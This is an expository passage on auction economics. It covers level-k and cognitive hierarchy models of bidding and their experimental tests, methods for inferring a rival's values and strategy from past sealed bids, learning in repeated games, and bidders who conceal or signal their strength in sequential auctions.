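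A type can also fit a person's bids without describing how the person thinks. In the Kagel–Levin second-price data, 32% of people bid above their estimates, as truthful level-2 bidders would. Crawford and Iriberri doubt that these people reasoned through two steps. They suspect the bidders knew they would not have to pay their own bids and overlooked the risk of winning at too high a price.

### Cognitive hierarchy

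A level-2 bidder who thinks that every rival is level 1 is oddly certain. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), each bidder instead believes that its rivals are a mixture of all the levels below its own. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 fitted many games. At that average, 22% of people are level 0, 33% are level 1, 25% are level 2, 13% are level 3 and 7% are higher.

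Each bidder knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but doesn't realise that anyone reasons as deeply as itself. A level-k bidder therefore believes that the share of rivals at a lower level h is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

With τ at 1.5, a level-2 bidder thinks that 40% of its rivals are level 0 and 60% are level 1. A level-3 bidder thinks that 28% are level 0, 41% are level 1 and 31% are level 2. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) points out that some economists use "level-k" for both models. Crawford and Iriberri expected a cognitive hierarchy to give results close to theirs in auctions, and chose the simpler level-k model because it had at least as much experimental support.

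### Two auctions that separate the theories

The private-value evidence for level-k bidding was thin because the Goeree, Holt and Palfrey auctions barely distinguish it from equilibrium bidding. Rasooly (2021), in *Going... going... wrong*, looked for auctions simple enough for people to understand but in which the two theories made very different predictions. Both auctions had two bidders, with values drawn uniformly from the whole numbers from 0 to 100.

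One was an all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder wins but both pay what they bid. A level-1 bidder expects the rival to bid each whole number from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Raising its bid by 1 improves its chance of winning by 1 in 101, which is worth less than 1 even to someone who values the item at 100, so it always bids 0. A level-2 bidder bids 1 to beat it, and a level-3 bidder bids 2. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids about v²/200, which is 18 for a value of 60 and 50 for a value of 100.

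The other was a first-price auction in which each bid had a 50% chance of being cancelled. A level-1 bidder again bids 0, hoping that the rival's bid is cancelled and its own is not. A level-2 bidder bids at most 1, and a level-3 bidder at most 2. The equilibrium bid for a bidder with value v is about v²/(200 + 2v), or 11 for a value of 60 and 25 for a value of 100.

Rasooly ran both auctions online with 84 Oxford students, who first had to pass a quiz on the rules. They played two rounds of each auction, never faced the same opponent twice in the same format, and did not learn how others had bid. In each round they stated a bid for each of ten possible values, and one of those bids counted. Two-thirds of the students could bid any whole number, and the rest could bid only multiples of 5.

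Bids were far higher than level-1 to level-3 bidders would make. In the first-price auction with whole-number bids, the average bid was 46% of the average value, while equilibrium predicted about 20%. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of each theory's prediction errors, on the same scale as the bids. Rasooly calculated the level-k model's error for each bid using whichever level from 1 to 3 came closest.

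| Auction | Error of equilibrium | Error of level-k |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, whole numbers | 15.1 | 21.3 |
| First-price, multiples of 5 | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| All-pay, whole numbers | 13.3 | 19.8 |
| All-pay, multiples of 5 | 14.3 | 24.0 |

Equilibrium predicted bids better, but its errors were still large relative to the average bids of 22 to 25. Some students could bid only multiples of 5. In the level-k model, each level outbids the one below by the smallest possible step, so this restriction should have made bids about five times as high. Instead, the average bid barely changed in the first-price auction and rose from 22 to 25 in the all-pay auction.

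With no limit on the levels, the model fitted better, but typically by placing people at levels 30 to 35, which are not believable as descriptions of thought. Levels that high fit because the predicted bids rise by only one with each level, so they take many levels to approach the bids people actually made. Switching to a cognitive hierarchy model made essentially no difference. Allowing for risk aversion improved the fit of both theories but didn't change which did better.

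Rasooly also asked the students to explain their bids. About 55% mentioned the trade-off between winning more often and paying more, but only two reasoned about how the opponent would bid. One of them worked out that a bid near zero was sensible because the opponent's bid might be cancelled, then bid slightly higher in case the opponent had thought of the same thing.

These results count against level-k as a general account of bidding, but they come from two unusual auctions that Rasooly chose because low levels predict almost only tiny bids. In these auctions, anything else that raises bids, such as enjoying a win, would count against level-k more than against equilibrium. A profiler using either theory would still have needed to look at the bids. In the all-pay auction, the best response to the students' actual bids was to bid nothing, whatever the item was worth.

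### Bidding against oneself

The common-value evidence faces a different challenge. In both level-k and cursed equilibrium models, the winner's curse comes from mistaken beliefs about rivals, so it should shrink when people have good reason to hold correct beliefs. *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* (Ivanov, Levin and Niederle, 2010) tested this prediction on students at Ohio State University.

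In their second-price auction, two bidders each receive a whole number from 0 to 10, and the item is worth the higher of the two. Bidders have no reason to bid below their own number, because the item is always worth at least that much. If nobody does, bidding above one's own number can only add wins at a price equal to or above the item's value. Overbidding therefore makes sense only for a bidder who expects the rival to underbid. A random level-1 bidder expects this and bids the item's average value given its own number, which is 5 if that number is 0 and 6.4 if it is 5.

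The students played 11 rounds without feedback, receiving each number once, and then another 11 against a computer that copied their own bids from the first part. Anyone who had overbid now faced a known overbidder and should have bid less. In the main version, 62 students had to remember their earlier bids, while another 46 could see them on the screen. A third group of 26 played under a rule that banned bids below one's own number, which removed the reason for overbidding from the start. Ivanov and colleagues found little evidence that behaviour differed between these conditions, and concluded that beliefs were probably not the cause of the winner's curse.

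Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, replied that this conclusion misused theoretical arguments and that belief-based models were compatible with some of the observations. The test can be weak at low numbers. For example, a level-1 bidder with a 2 bids 5.3 in the first part. Its computer copy never bids less than 5, so in the second part any bid below 5 always loses and is as good as bidding 2. Lowering the bid from 5.3 to just under 5 is therefore a best response, even though the new bid still looks like heavy overbidding. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that continued overbidding can be a best response, but argue that bids should at least have fallen.

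Bidders also had little incentive to change. A level-1 bidder who repeated its first-part bids would have earned about $1.50 less over the 11 rounds than one who switched to bidding its own number. The results could therefore reflect mistakes that cost bidders little. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey have proposed an explanation of this kind using quantal response equilibrium, as Koch and Penczynski note in their study of the winner's curse.

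Other experiments also suggest that beliefs about rivals do not fully explain the winner's curse. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, found that people still fell for the curse in a related buying game with no human opponent to misjudge. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, measured these two skills separately and found that both helped bidders correct for the curse.

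Ivanov and colleagues mention one interpretation under which the model's predictions would still hold. People may follow a rule of thumb, such as bidding what the item is worth on average given their own information, and so bid like level-1 bidders without holding any beliefs about rivals. A profiler would predict the same bid in either case, but only a true level-1 bidder would change its bids on learning how its rivals really behave. A rule-of-thumb bidder would keep bidding the same way and so remain exploitable for longer.

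### Evidence from electricity auctions

Laboratory subjects are mostly students playing for small sums, but Hortaçsu, Luco, Puller and Zhu (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, studied companies that bid to supply electricity in Texas. They had detailed data on generating costs, so they could compare each company's bids with the bids that would have been most profitable for it. Large companies bid fairly close to equilibrium. Some small companies persistently asked such high prices for extra power that they sold too little of it. The researchers modeled these differences with a cognitive hierarchy and estimated higher levels of reasoning for larger companies.

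Rasooly points out that this study does not test the hierarchy against equilibrium, so it cannot show whether the companies reason in steps. The study does provide field evidence that bidders in the same market can differ in skill for a long time, even with real money at stake. A profiler could learn to predict the small companies' bids whether or not low-level reasoning explains them.

### What a rival's level is worth

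In the private-value auctions with evenly spread values, knowing a rival's level doesn't help a bidder, because every level from 1 upwards makes the same bid. It doesn't help in the first-price oil auction either. Level-1 companies bid more than the others there, but the best response to them is still to bid about 12 below one's estimate, as in equilibrium.

In the second-price oil auction, a rival's level can matter a great deal. Suppose a company would bid 6 below its estimate if it knew nothing about its three rivals. If all three are level 1, it would do better to bid 8 below, but this raises its average profit only from about $95,000 to $119,000 because its rivals overbid so much that little profit is left. If all three are random level 2, they are too cautious, and the best response is to bid 6.5 above its estimate, which raises its average profit from $1.57 million to $2.23 million.

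If the second profile is wrong and the three supposedly cautious rivals are level 1, bidding 6.5 above the estimate loses $2.2 million on average. The company would need to be about 78% sure that its rivals were level 2 before this bid beat the equilibrium one. In three of Crawford and Iriberri's four data sets, most people were level 1 and few were level 2, so a company that knew nothing else about its rivals should not make this bid.

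A level would be more useful if a profiler could measure it in one setting and rely on it in another. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested this by having people play two families of games, one of four new games in which players try to undercut each other and one of two-person guessing games. The strictest form of the theory requires each person to keep the same level in every game. A weaker form requires only that people keep the same ranking, so that someone who reasons more deeply than another in one game also does so in the next. Neither held between the two families, and the estimated levels were uncorrelated. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other.

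Rasooly found the same when comparing auctions with the 11–20 game. In the original version of that game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point, 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on, which makes a player's level easy to identify. Players' levels in a variant of this game had a correlation of 0.00 with their levels in the first-price auction and −0.09 with their levels in the all-pay auction. The samples were small, and the data would also fit a true correlation of about 0.3, but even that would be a weak basis for profiling a bidder.

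One reason levels may not carry over is that they partly reflect what people think of their opponents. Someone capable of three steps will use only one if they expect the others to use none. A profiler should therefore estimate a rival's level from auctions of the same kind, with similar competition. The same caution applies to levels that researchers have estimated for language models.

### How many steps should a profiler take?

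Computer scientists have studied how much deeper reasoning helps by using software agents, whose depth of reasoning they can set exactly. Vidal and Durfee (1998), in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, simulated buyers and sellers of information. The simplest agents learned only from their own results, while deeper ones modelled the other agents, or modelled how the others modelled them. Buyers who modelled sellers could avoid being cheated by them. The benefit of a deeper model depended on price volatility, and when prices were stable an agent could do nearly as well by taking them as given.

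Hu and Wellman (1998, *Online Learning about Other Agents in a Dynamic Multiagent System*) simulated a double auction, where buyers and sellers both submit bids, with agents that reasoned about each other at different depths. Agents that learned about others did better on average than those that did not. Among the learners, those that assumed the least about how others reasoned generally did best, because more elaborate assumptions were often wrong.

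*How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) compared agents with different orders of theory of mind in four competitive games, including one in which players bid with a limited set of tokens. First-order agents clearly beat opponents with no theory of mind, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones, but third-order reasoning added much less. The agents tracked how well each order of reasoning had predicted their opponent, and could use a lower order against a simple rival.

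## Learning a rival's values and strategy from past sealed bids

A bidder who meets the same rival every month can build up a record of the rival's sealed bids. To turn that record into a profile, the bidder must assume something about how the rival chooses its bids. The three methods below make different assumptions. To make them easier to follow, we assume for now that the rival never distorts its bids to mislead anyone.

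### Updating beliefs about a few types

The most direct method is to list the types of bidder the rival might be and update the probability of each type after every bid. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made the observed bid, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two bidders compete in a series of first-price auctions, and each draws a new private value for every auction, spread evenly from 0 to 100. One of them, the profiler, thinks its rival always bids the same fraction of its value, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and initially considers the three equally likely. The 0.3 type's bids are spread evenly from 0 to 30, so each whole-number bid in that range has about a 1 in 30 chance. The chance is about 1 in 50 for the 0.5 type, whose bids go up to 50, and about 1 in 80 for the 0.8 type, whose bids go up to 80. Over the next four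 auctions, the rival bids 12, 25, 8 and 41.

| Latest bid | Bids 0.3 of value | Bids 0.5 of value | Bids 0.8 of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| 25 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 8 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 41 | 0% | 87% | 13% |

Each of the first three bids favours the 0.3 type by the same amount, because that type bids within a narrower range, which makes each bid in that range more likely. After those three bids, the best bid for a profiler with a value of 80 is 30 instead of the equilibrium 40. The fourth bid, 41, rules out the 0.3 type, which could never bid that amount, so the profiler's best bid returns to 40.

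Relying so heavily on one bid is risky because the rival may have made a mistake. If the profiler assumes that each bid has a 5% chance of being a random number from 0 to 100, the 0.3 type still has a 9% probability after the bid of 41.

A type missing from the profiler's list is harder to fix. A rival that bids 0.4 of its value will eventually bid above 30, and from then on, as data accumulates, the profiler will assign more and more probability to the wrong type, one that bids half its value. The damage is small here, about 1 per auction, because the nearest type on the list is close to the true one.

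### Working back from bids to values

The second method rearranges the formula for the best first-price bid to give v = b + G(b)/g(b), where G(b) is again the chance that the highest rival bid is below b, and g(b) is its rate of increase. Suppose that all n bidders draw their bids independently from the same distribution. Write H(b) for the share of one bidder's bids that fall below b, and h(b) for how densely its bids cluster around b. All n − 1 opponents bid below b with probability H(b)^(n − 1), and the formula becomes

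v = b + H(b) / ((n − 1)h(b)).

Every term on the right side of the equation can be estimated from past bids. In the sale of the antique clock, three bidders spread their bids evenly from 0 to about 67, so H(b)/h(b) equals b and v equals 1.5b. Multiplying the bids of 60, 48 and 20 by 1.5 recovers the true values of 90, 72 and 30.

*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that an analyst can recover the whole distribution of private values from the bids and the number of bidders, without assuming its shape. *Structural Models of Auctions*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes their estimator in two steps. The analyst first estimates the distribution of bids, then uses it to calculate the private value behind each bid.

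The method needs a lot of data, because h(b) is hard to measure. Suppose a two-bidder market has produced 200 bids, of which 120 are below 30 and 16 lie between 28 and 32. Then H(30) is 0.6 and h(30) is 0.02, so a bid of 30 implies a value of 60. If only 12 bids had happened to fall between 28 and 32, the same bid would imply a value of 70.

The formula also assumes that bidders best-respond to the bids they actually face, as they do in equilibrium. For two bidders whose bids are uniformly distributed from zero, it estimates each value as twice the bid. If both bidders bid 0.3 of their values, one with a value of 80 bids 24, and the formula underestimates that value as 48. If they bid 0.8 of their values instead, one with a value of 90 bids 72, and the formula overestimates that value as 144. The profiler can't detect either error from the bids alone, because equilibrium bidders with other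 values would produce the same bids.

Smaller departures from equilibrium bidding cause smaller errors in the estimated values. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, uninformed students bid about 80% of their values instead of the equilibrium 75%. If those bids were evenly spread, the formula would overstate the students' values by about 7%.

### Low values or heavy shading

Estimates of a rival's values from its bids can be wrong without the profiler noticing, because a low bid may come from a low value or from bidding far below a high one. Bids spread evenly from 0 to 30 could come from a rival with values up to 100 who bids 30% of its value, one with values up to 60 who bids half, or one with values up to 30 who bids its full value. All three are equally likely to produce any given series of bids, so a profiler who starts by thinking them equally likely will still think so after a thousand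 bids.

However a rival's bids are distributed, any rule under which bids rise with values could have produced them, given some distribution of values. The profiler therefore needs an assumption from outside the record. The worked update assumed that values run from 0 to 100, and Guerre and colleagues assumed equilibrium.

Other auctions can provide some of the missing evidence. A sensible rival bids its full value in a second-price auction for a private-value item, so its bids there reveal its values. But Andreoni and colleagues' experiment showed that not every bidder does this. A change in the number of bidders can also help, because it affects the bids of a rival playing the equilibrium strategy but not those of a rival who always bids the same fraction of its value. This test works only if values stay the same when the number of bidders changes, but the most desirable items often attract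 the most bidders.

A profiler can infer a rival's relative values with fewer assumptions than its exact values require. Suppose a family bids 40 for houses with a garden and 20 for similar houses without one. If it always bids the same fraction of its value, it values the houses with a garden twice as much, whatever that fraction is. But the ratio of its bids may not match the ratio of its values if it bids a smaller fraction when it expects little competition.

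### Best-responding to past bids

A profiler can choose its next bid against the same competition without separating the rival's values from its shading. The profiler's best bid depends only on how likely each bid is to win, which it can estimate from how often the rival made each bid in the past. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, a player does this by assuming that the rival's next move will follow the frequencies of its past moves and best-responding to those frequencies.

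Take the same four bids of 8, 12, 25 and 41, and a profiler with a value of 80.

| Bid just above | Share of past bids beaten | Profit from a win | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 4 | 72 | 18 |
| 12 | 2 in 4 | 68 | 34 |
| 25 | 3 in 4 | 55 | 41 |
| 41 | 4 in 4 | 39 | 39 |

Under fictitious play, the profiler bids just above 25. If the rival really bids half its value, this earns 27.5 on average, compared with 32 from bidding 40. If the rival's next bid is 33, the fictitious-play bid jumps to just above 41. Updating over types gave a steadier answer from the same four bids because it assumed that bids were evenly spread. Fictitious play assumes much less about the rival, so it needs more bids. With a long record, though, it would find the right response even against the 0.4 bidder missing from the profiler's list.

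Plain fictitious play weights all past bids equally, which suits a rival who never changes. A common variant multiplies a bid's weight by a number δ below 1 for each round that passes. If δ is 0.5 and the rival bid 12, 25, 8 and then 41, the latest bid gets 8/15 of the total weight. The profiler then bids just above 41. A low δ lets the profiler follow a rival whose habits change, but makes it rely mostly on a few recent bids.

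### What the auctioneer reveals

These methods assume that the profiler sees every bid, but many auctioneers reveal less. Suppose the auctioneer announces only the winning bid, and the profiler bids 40 every time against a rival whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. The profiler sees the rival's bid only when the rival wins, so the bids it sees average 45, while the rival's true average is 25. A profiler that applied fictitious play to the visible bids would badly overestimate the rival's bids.

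The profiler can correct for this by counting each win as a rival bid somewhere below 40. In the earlier example with three types, a bid of 40 always beats the 0.3 type, beats the 0.5 type 80% of the time and beats the 0.8 type half the time. If the types are equally likely at first, ten wins in a row raise the probability of the 0.3 type to 90%. But the wins give no direct evidence of how far below 40 the rival bid, so the profiler has to infer from its list of types that 30 would have been enough.

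To see the highest rival bid directly, the profiler has to bid low and risk losing. A winning bidder learns only that the highest rival bid was lower, which *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* calls the "curse" of censored feedback. The paper assumes that the highest rival bid follows a fixed but unknown distribution. It measures the cost of learning by regret, the total profit the learner gives up over T auctions compared with a bidder who knew that distribution from the start.

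A simple plan is to bid zero for a while, watch what wins, and then best-respond for the rest of the auctions. With the best split between the two stages, regret over T auctions grows in proportion to T^(2/3). The paper's algorithms reduce this to roughly √T, and no algorithm can do substantially better. They rely on a low bid being more informative than a high one. After bidding 20, a bidder can work out how any higher bid would have done, because either the 20 won and a higher bid would have won too, or it lost and the bidder saw the winning bid.

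A bidder whose regret over T auctions grows as √T needs four times as many auctions to halve its average loss per auction, while one whose regret grows as T^(2/3) needs eight times as many.

*The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) studies bidders who also don't know what an item is worth to them until they win it. Advertisers are often in this position because they learn whether people click on an ad only after buying the space. The table shows how worst-case regret grows, ignoring minor factors, when the distribution of values and rival bids stays the same from one auction to the next.

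| What the bidder sees afterwards | Own value known before bidding | Own value known only after winning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rival bid | √T or better | √T |
| Winning bid only | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Only whether it won | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3), or T in bad cases |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measure regret against the best single bid repeated in every auction. Still, a plausible reason that announcing only the winning bid does more harm in the second column is that the bidder has to win to learn what the item is worth and lose to learn what its rivals bid. In the bad cases in the last row, values and rival bids are concentrated so that the bidder may never find the best bid, and its average loss need not shrink. Some advertising platforms avoid these problems by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won, as Google's Ad Manager has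 done.

These results concern only the highest rival bid, and profiling a particular rival requires more disclosure. If the auctioneer names only the winner and its bid, the record for a weak competitor contains only the few high bids with which it won. The museum won the clock sale, so it would learn only that the hotel and the collector had each bid less than 60.

### A new electricity market in Britain

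Laboratory auctions last an hour or two, so they show little about how firms learn over years. *Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) follows a new British market from its first day in November 2005 until October 2011. Power stations sold the grid operator, National Grid, the right to adjust their output at short notice to keep the frequency of the electricity supply stable. Stations had previously provided this service at a fixed price, but now they submitted a price each month and were paid that price for whatever National Grid used. National Grid did not always choose the cheapest station, because others could respond more precisely or were better placed. It published the bids, so firms could see all their rivals' prices.

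Prices took a long time to settle. The average rose from £3.1 per megawatt-hour to £7.2 by February 2007, as some firms experimented, some followed others and some left their bids unchanged for months. Drax, the largest seller, had raised its bids sharply. Two smaller competitors, Barking and Seabank, then cut theirs and took business from Drax, which lowered its bids too. The average price fell to £4.8 by May 2009, then stayed between £4.3 and £5.1. Doraszelski and colleagues conclude that the market took about three and a half years, or 42 monthly rounds, to reach a resting point consistent with equilibrium. Demand and the set of competitors barely changed during that time, so they attribute the price changes mainly to learning.

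To model the bids, the researchers needed each station's costs, but a seller's high price may reflect a high cost or a large markup, just as a buyer's low bid may reflect a low value or heavy shading. They assumed that firms made no systematic mistakes in the final, stable period. This is weaker than assuming equilibrium because it allows bids in individual months to be wrong as long as the errors average out. The estimated costs averaged £1.40, which is plausible given the old fixed price of about £1.70.

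They then compared several accounts of what firms expected their rivals to do. The table shows each account's average error in predicting the market price, in pounds per megawatt-hour. The middle column of figures allows for firms still learning how sensitive National Grid was to price.

| What firms expect of rivals | March 2007 to May 2009 | Same period, also learning about demand | June 2009 to October 2011 |
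|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's bids again | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Past bids, with weights halving each month | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| All past bids, equally weighted | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Equilibrium bids | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

While prices were falling, fictitious play predicted them much better than equilibrium did, if it gave most weight to recent bids. Once prices had settled, equilibrium did almost as well. Its later accuracy is partly a result of the method, because the researchers estimated costs from those same months by assuming that firms were bidding sensibly. They did not try to fit the first 16 months, when firms were experimenting in ways that neither theory covers. A good fit does not prove that firms reasoned as a model assumes. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, cite a finding that even experimental data have little power to distinguish between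 learning models.

Firms may have learned slowly because small mistakes cost them little, as in first-price auctions. The energy company RWE changed its bids in only 15 of the 72 months, and its bids were typically 23% away from those that would have been most profitable in hindsight. Doraszelski and colleagues estimate that this gap cost RWE about £768,000 over six years, or 3% of its profit from the market. Among the ten largest firms, the loss ranged from 0.5% to 8% of profit.

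Prices can also shift for reasons other than learning. *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (2025) describes a fast change in pricing among Chilean pharmacies after advertising restrictions removed much of the incentive to undercut competitors. A profiler should discount bids made before such a change, even if it has many of them.

### When both sides are learning

If the rival is also learning, its bidding changes as the profiler's bids change, so past bids may not show what it will do next. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions under which players still learn to predict each other. In their model, players repeat a game indefinitely. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff. A strategy is a complete plan for every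 possible history, so it includes how the player responds to what it learns. They prove that if the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, their predictions become accurate in the long run and play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The result depends on that compatibility, which holds if each player gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small. Economists call this a grain of truth. The profiler who considered only rivals bidding 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of their values had no grain of truth about the rival who bid 0.4. Adding more fixed fractions to the list would fix this but still leave out a rival who adjusts its bids as it learns. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, note that the general form of the condition is fairly mild in games with a fixed number of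 rounds. It is much stronger in endless games, where it also restricts beliefs about events that nobody could observe in finite time.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows why a player who tries to keep an open mind may still not meet the condition. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the first player follows a plan that involves no randomising, some plan for the second player would beat it in every round. If the first player could learn to predict that opposing plan, it would foresee the losses and change course, so its own plan would not have been the best choice. By following its plan anyway, the first player shows that it has effectively ruled out the opposing plan, which is just as simple and which an open-minded player should have allowed for.

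Nachbar's theorem generalises this to many repeated games. If both players' beliefs are even-handed in a sense he calls neutrality, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not play. For example, if each player expects the other to use a strategy that looks back at most three rounds, a player may need to remember much more than three rounds to exploit what it learns, and so it becomes the kind of opponent that the other did not expect. Nachbar concludes that caution and optimisation cannot guarantee that learning succeeds, though it still may. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only optimal strategies, not every possible one. They can do this in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, where players gain by matching each other.

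Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion that covers every method of learning from observed actions. They also use matching pennies, but make each player slightly unsure how much the other values the prizes. Suppose the players care only about the current round and both predict well. If neither randomises, each can predict the other's choice, and whoever is about to lose will switch. So at least one of them must be randomising. But a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it, and the chance of an exact tie is zero when the values it places on the prizes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly. Foster and Young extend the proof to players who care about the future, and show that serious errors keep recurring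 however long the game lasts.

An outside observer may still find a pattern. For example, if both players of matching pennies use fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach their equilibrium values, even though the players do not learn to predict each other's next move.

The theorem does not carry over directly to first-price auctions in which bidders draw new private values each time. A bidder's bids then vary because its value changes, not because it randomises, so a rival can learn how often it makes each bid. The difficulty is more likely to arise when a bidder's value stays the same and its rivals know it. In Vickrey's example, the bidder had to randomise because its value was known. Like a matching-pennies player, it would have little reason to randomise in exactly the right proportions.

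## Rivals who know their bids are being studied: concealment, false signals and tacit collusion

The methods for learning from past bids assume that the rival never bids to mislead. But a rival who knows that others will study its bid has to weigh what the bid earns today against what it reveals for the next auction. It may bid low to look weak or, in some common-value auctions, high to look strong.

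### Bidding low to look weak

Suppose two bidders compete for two identical clocks, sold one at a time in first-price auctions, and the auctioneer publishes both bids after the first auction. A strong bidder values each clock at $200, and a weak bidder values each at $100. Each bidder is equally likely to be strong or weak and remains the same type in both auctions. Weak bidders always bid $100, and a coin toss settles ties.

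Suppose at first that strong bidders always bid more than 100, so the published bids show who is strong. If both bidders are strong, they bid each other up to 200 for the second clock and make no profit. If only one is strong, it wins the second clock for just over 100. The table shows what a strong bidder can expect against a rival who behaves this way and assumes that everyone else does too.

| First bid | Profit on first clock | Profit on second clock | Total |
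|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Exactly 100 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

A bid just above 100 wins the first clock whenever the rival is weak. A bid of exactly 100 wins only half of those times, by coin toss, but it leads the rival to think the bidder is weak. Even a strong rival will then offer only slightly more than 100 for the second clock, so the bidder can outbid it cheaply.

Hiding therefore costs 50 on average if the rival is weak and gains 100 if the rival is strong. If q is the chance that a rival is strong, hiding pays when q > (1 − q)/2, or q > 1/3.

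Hiding works less well once rivals expect it. In equilibrium, a strong bidder hides about 24% of the time, and a first bid of 100 lowers the rival's estimate of the probability that the bidder is strong from 50% to 19%, instead of to zero. A strong bidder then earns about 112 over the two auctions, compared with 100 if nobody hid. Hiding requires second-order theory of mind, because the bidder has to predict what its rival will conclude from the bid.

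The idea goes back to Ortega Reichert's 1968 thesis, in which a bidder's values in two auctions are correlated, giving it a reason to bid low in the first. *An Experimental Study of Information Revelation Policies in Sequential Auctions* (Cason, Kannan and Siebert, 2010) lists the thesis among the first studies of auction sequences in which the winner of one auction also bids in the next.

### When strong and weak bidders bid alike

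Economists say that bidders of different types pool when they make the same bid and separate when their bids differ. In the two-clock example, strong bidders do not always pool. If they did, one of them could bid slightly over 100, win the first clock for certain instead of half the time, and lose nothing later, because it would earn 50 on average from the second clock whether or not its rival knew it was strong.

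Complete pooling needs a longer series of auctions. Bergemann and Hörner's *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (2010), the working paper behind their 2018 article, studies an endless series of first-price auctions among the same N bidders. Each bidder has a high or low private value that never changes. A profit in the next auction is worth δ times the same profit now, where δ is a number below 1 that measures patience.

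Suppose that everyone bids the low value, 100 in the clock example. A strong bidder then wins one auction in N, at a profit of 100. If it bids slightly more, it makes 100 at once, but its rivals learn that it is strong. From then on it can expect to profit only if all the others are weak, which has probability (1 − q)^(N − 1). If the auctioneer publishes only the winning bid, pooling is an equilibrium when

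1/N ≥ (1 − δ) + δ(1 − q)^(N − 1).

The condition is slightly stricter if the auctioneer publishes every bid, but the difference disappears as bidders become very patient. The table gives the thresholds for very patient bidders when all bids are public.

| Number of bidders | Separation fails when q is above | Complete pooling is possible when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
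| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 23% |

Between the two thresholds, strong bidders sometimes hide their strength. Both thresholds fall as the number of bidders grows, because a bidder exposed as strong is more likely to face another strong one.

Complete pooling makes the bidding record useless for estimating values. If strong and weak bidders always bid 100, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each type unchanged, and a profiler who starts out thinking a rival is 50% likely to be strong will still think so after a thousand auctions.

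The record still predicts the next bid correctly, but acting on that prediction can backfire. A profiler using fictitious play would see that 100 always ties for first place and would bid just above it. This works once, but it reveals that the profiler is strong, and any strong rivals then stop bidding 100.

### Bidding high to look strong

Sushil Bikhchandani showed in 1988 that a bidder in repeated second-price auctions with common values can profit from being known as aggressive, because its reputation makes the winner's curse worse for its rivals.

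In Avery and Kagel's experiment, the item is worth the sum of two bidders' numbers, and the equilibrium bid is twice one's own number. If one bidder becomes known for bidding 1 more than that, the other would lose money on any narrow win, so its best response is to bid 1 less than twice its number. The aggressive bidder then wins more often and pays less when it wins, because the price is its rival's lower bid. If all numbers from 1 to 4 are equally likely, the aggressive bidder's average profit rises from 0.50 to 1.15, while its rival's falls from 0.50 to 0.15. The aggressive bid is also a best response to the cautious one, so neither bidder has a reason to change.

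In Bikhchandani's model, if a rival even slightly suspects that an ordinary bidder is aggressive by nature, that bidder will bid high in the early auctions to maintain the suspicion. A profiler who sees high early bids could therefore mistake an ordinary bidder for an aggressive one.

A reputation for aggressive bidding has no effect in a second-price auction with private values, because rivals should bid their values regardless. In a first-price auction, the reputation is expensive to build because the aggressive bidder pays its own high bid whenever it wins.

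### Whether the auctioneer should publish bids

Pooling requires rivals to see each other's bids, so the auctioneer can discourage it by publishing less. Cason and colleagues report that cities often reveal every bid for a construction contract, while Bergemann and Hörner report that London's bus-route auctions disclose only the winning bid.

Bergemann and Hörner compare three rules for what bidders learn after each auction. Under the most secretive rule, each bidder learns only whether it won. Complete pooling, in which every bidder bids 100 and a coin toss decides the winner, then cannot be an equilibrium. A strong bidder can always win by bidding slightly more than 100, and its rivals will attribute their losses to the coin toss.

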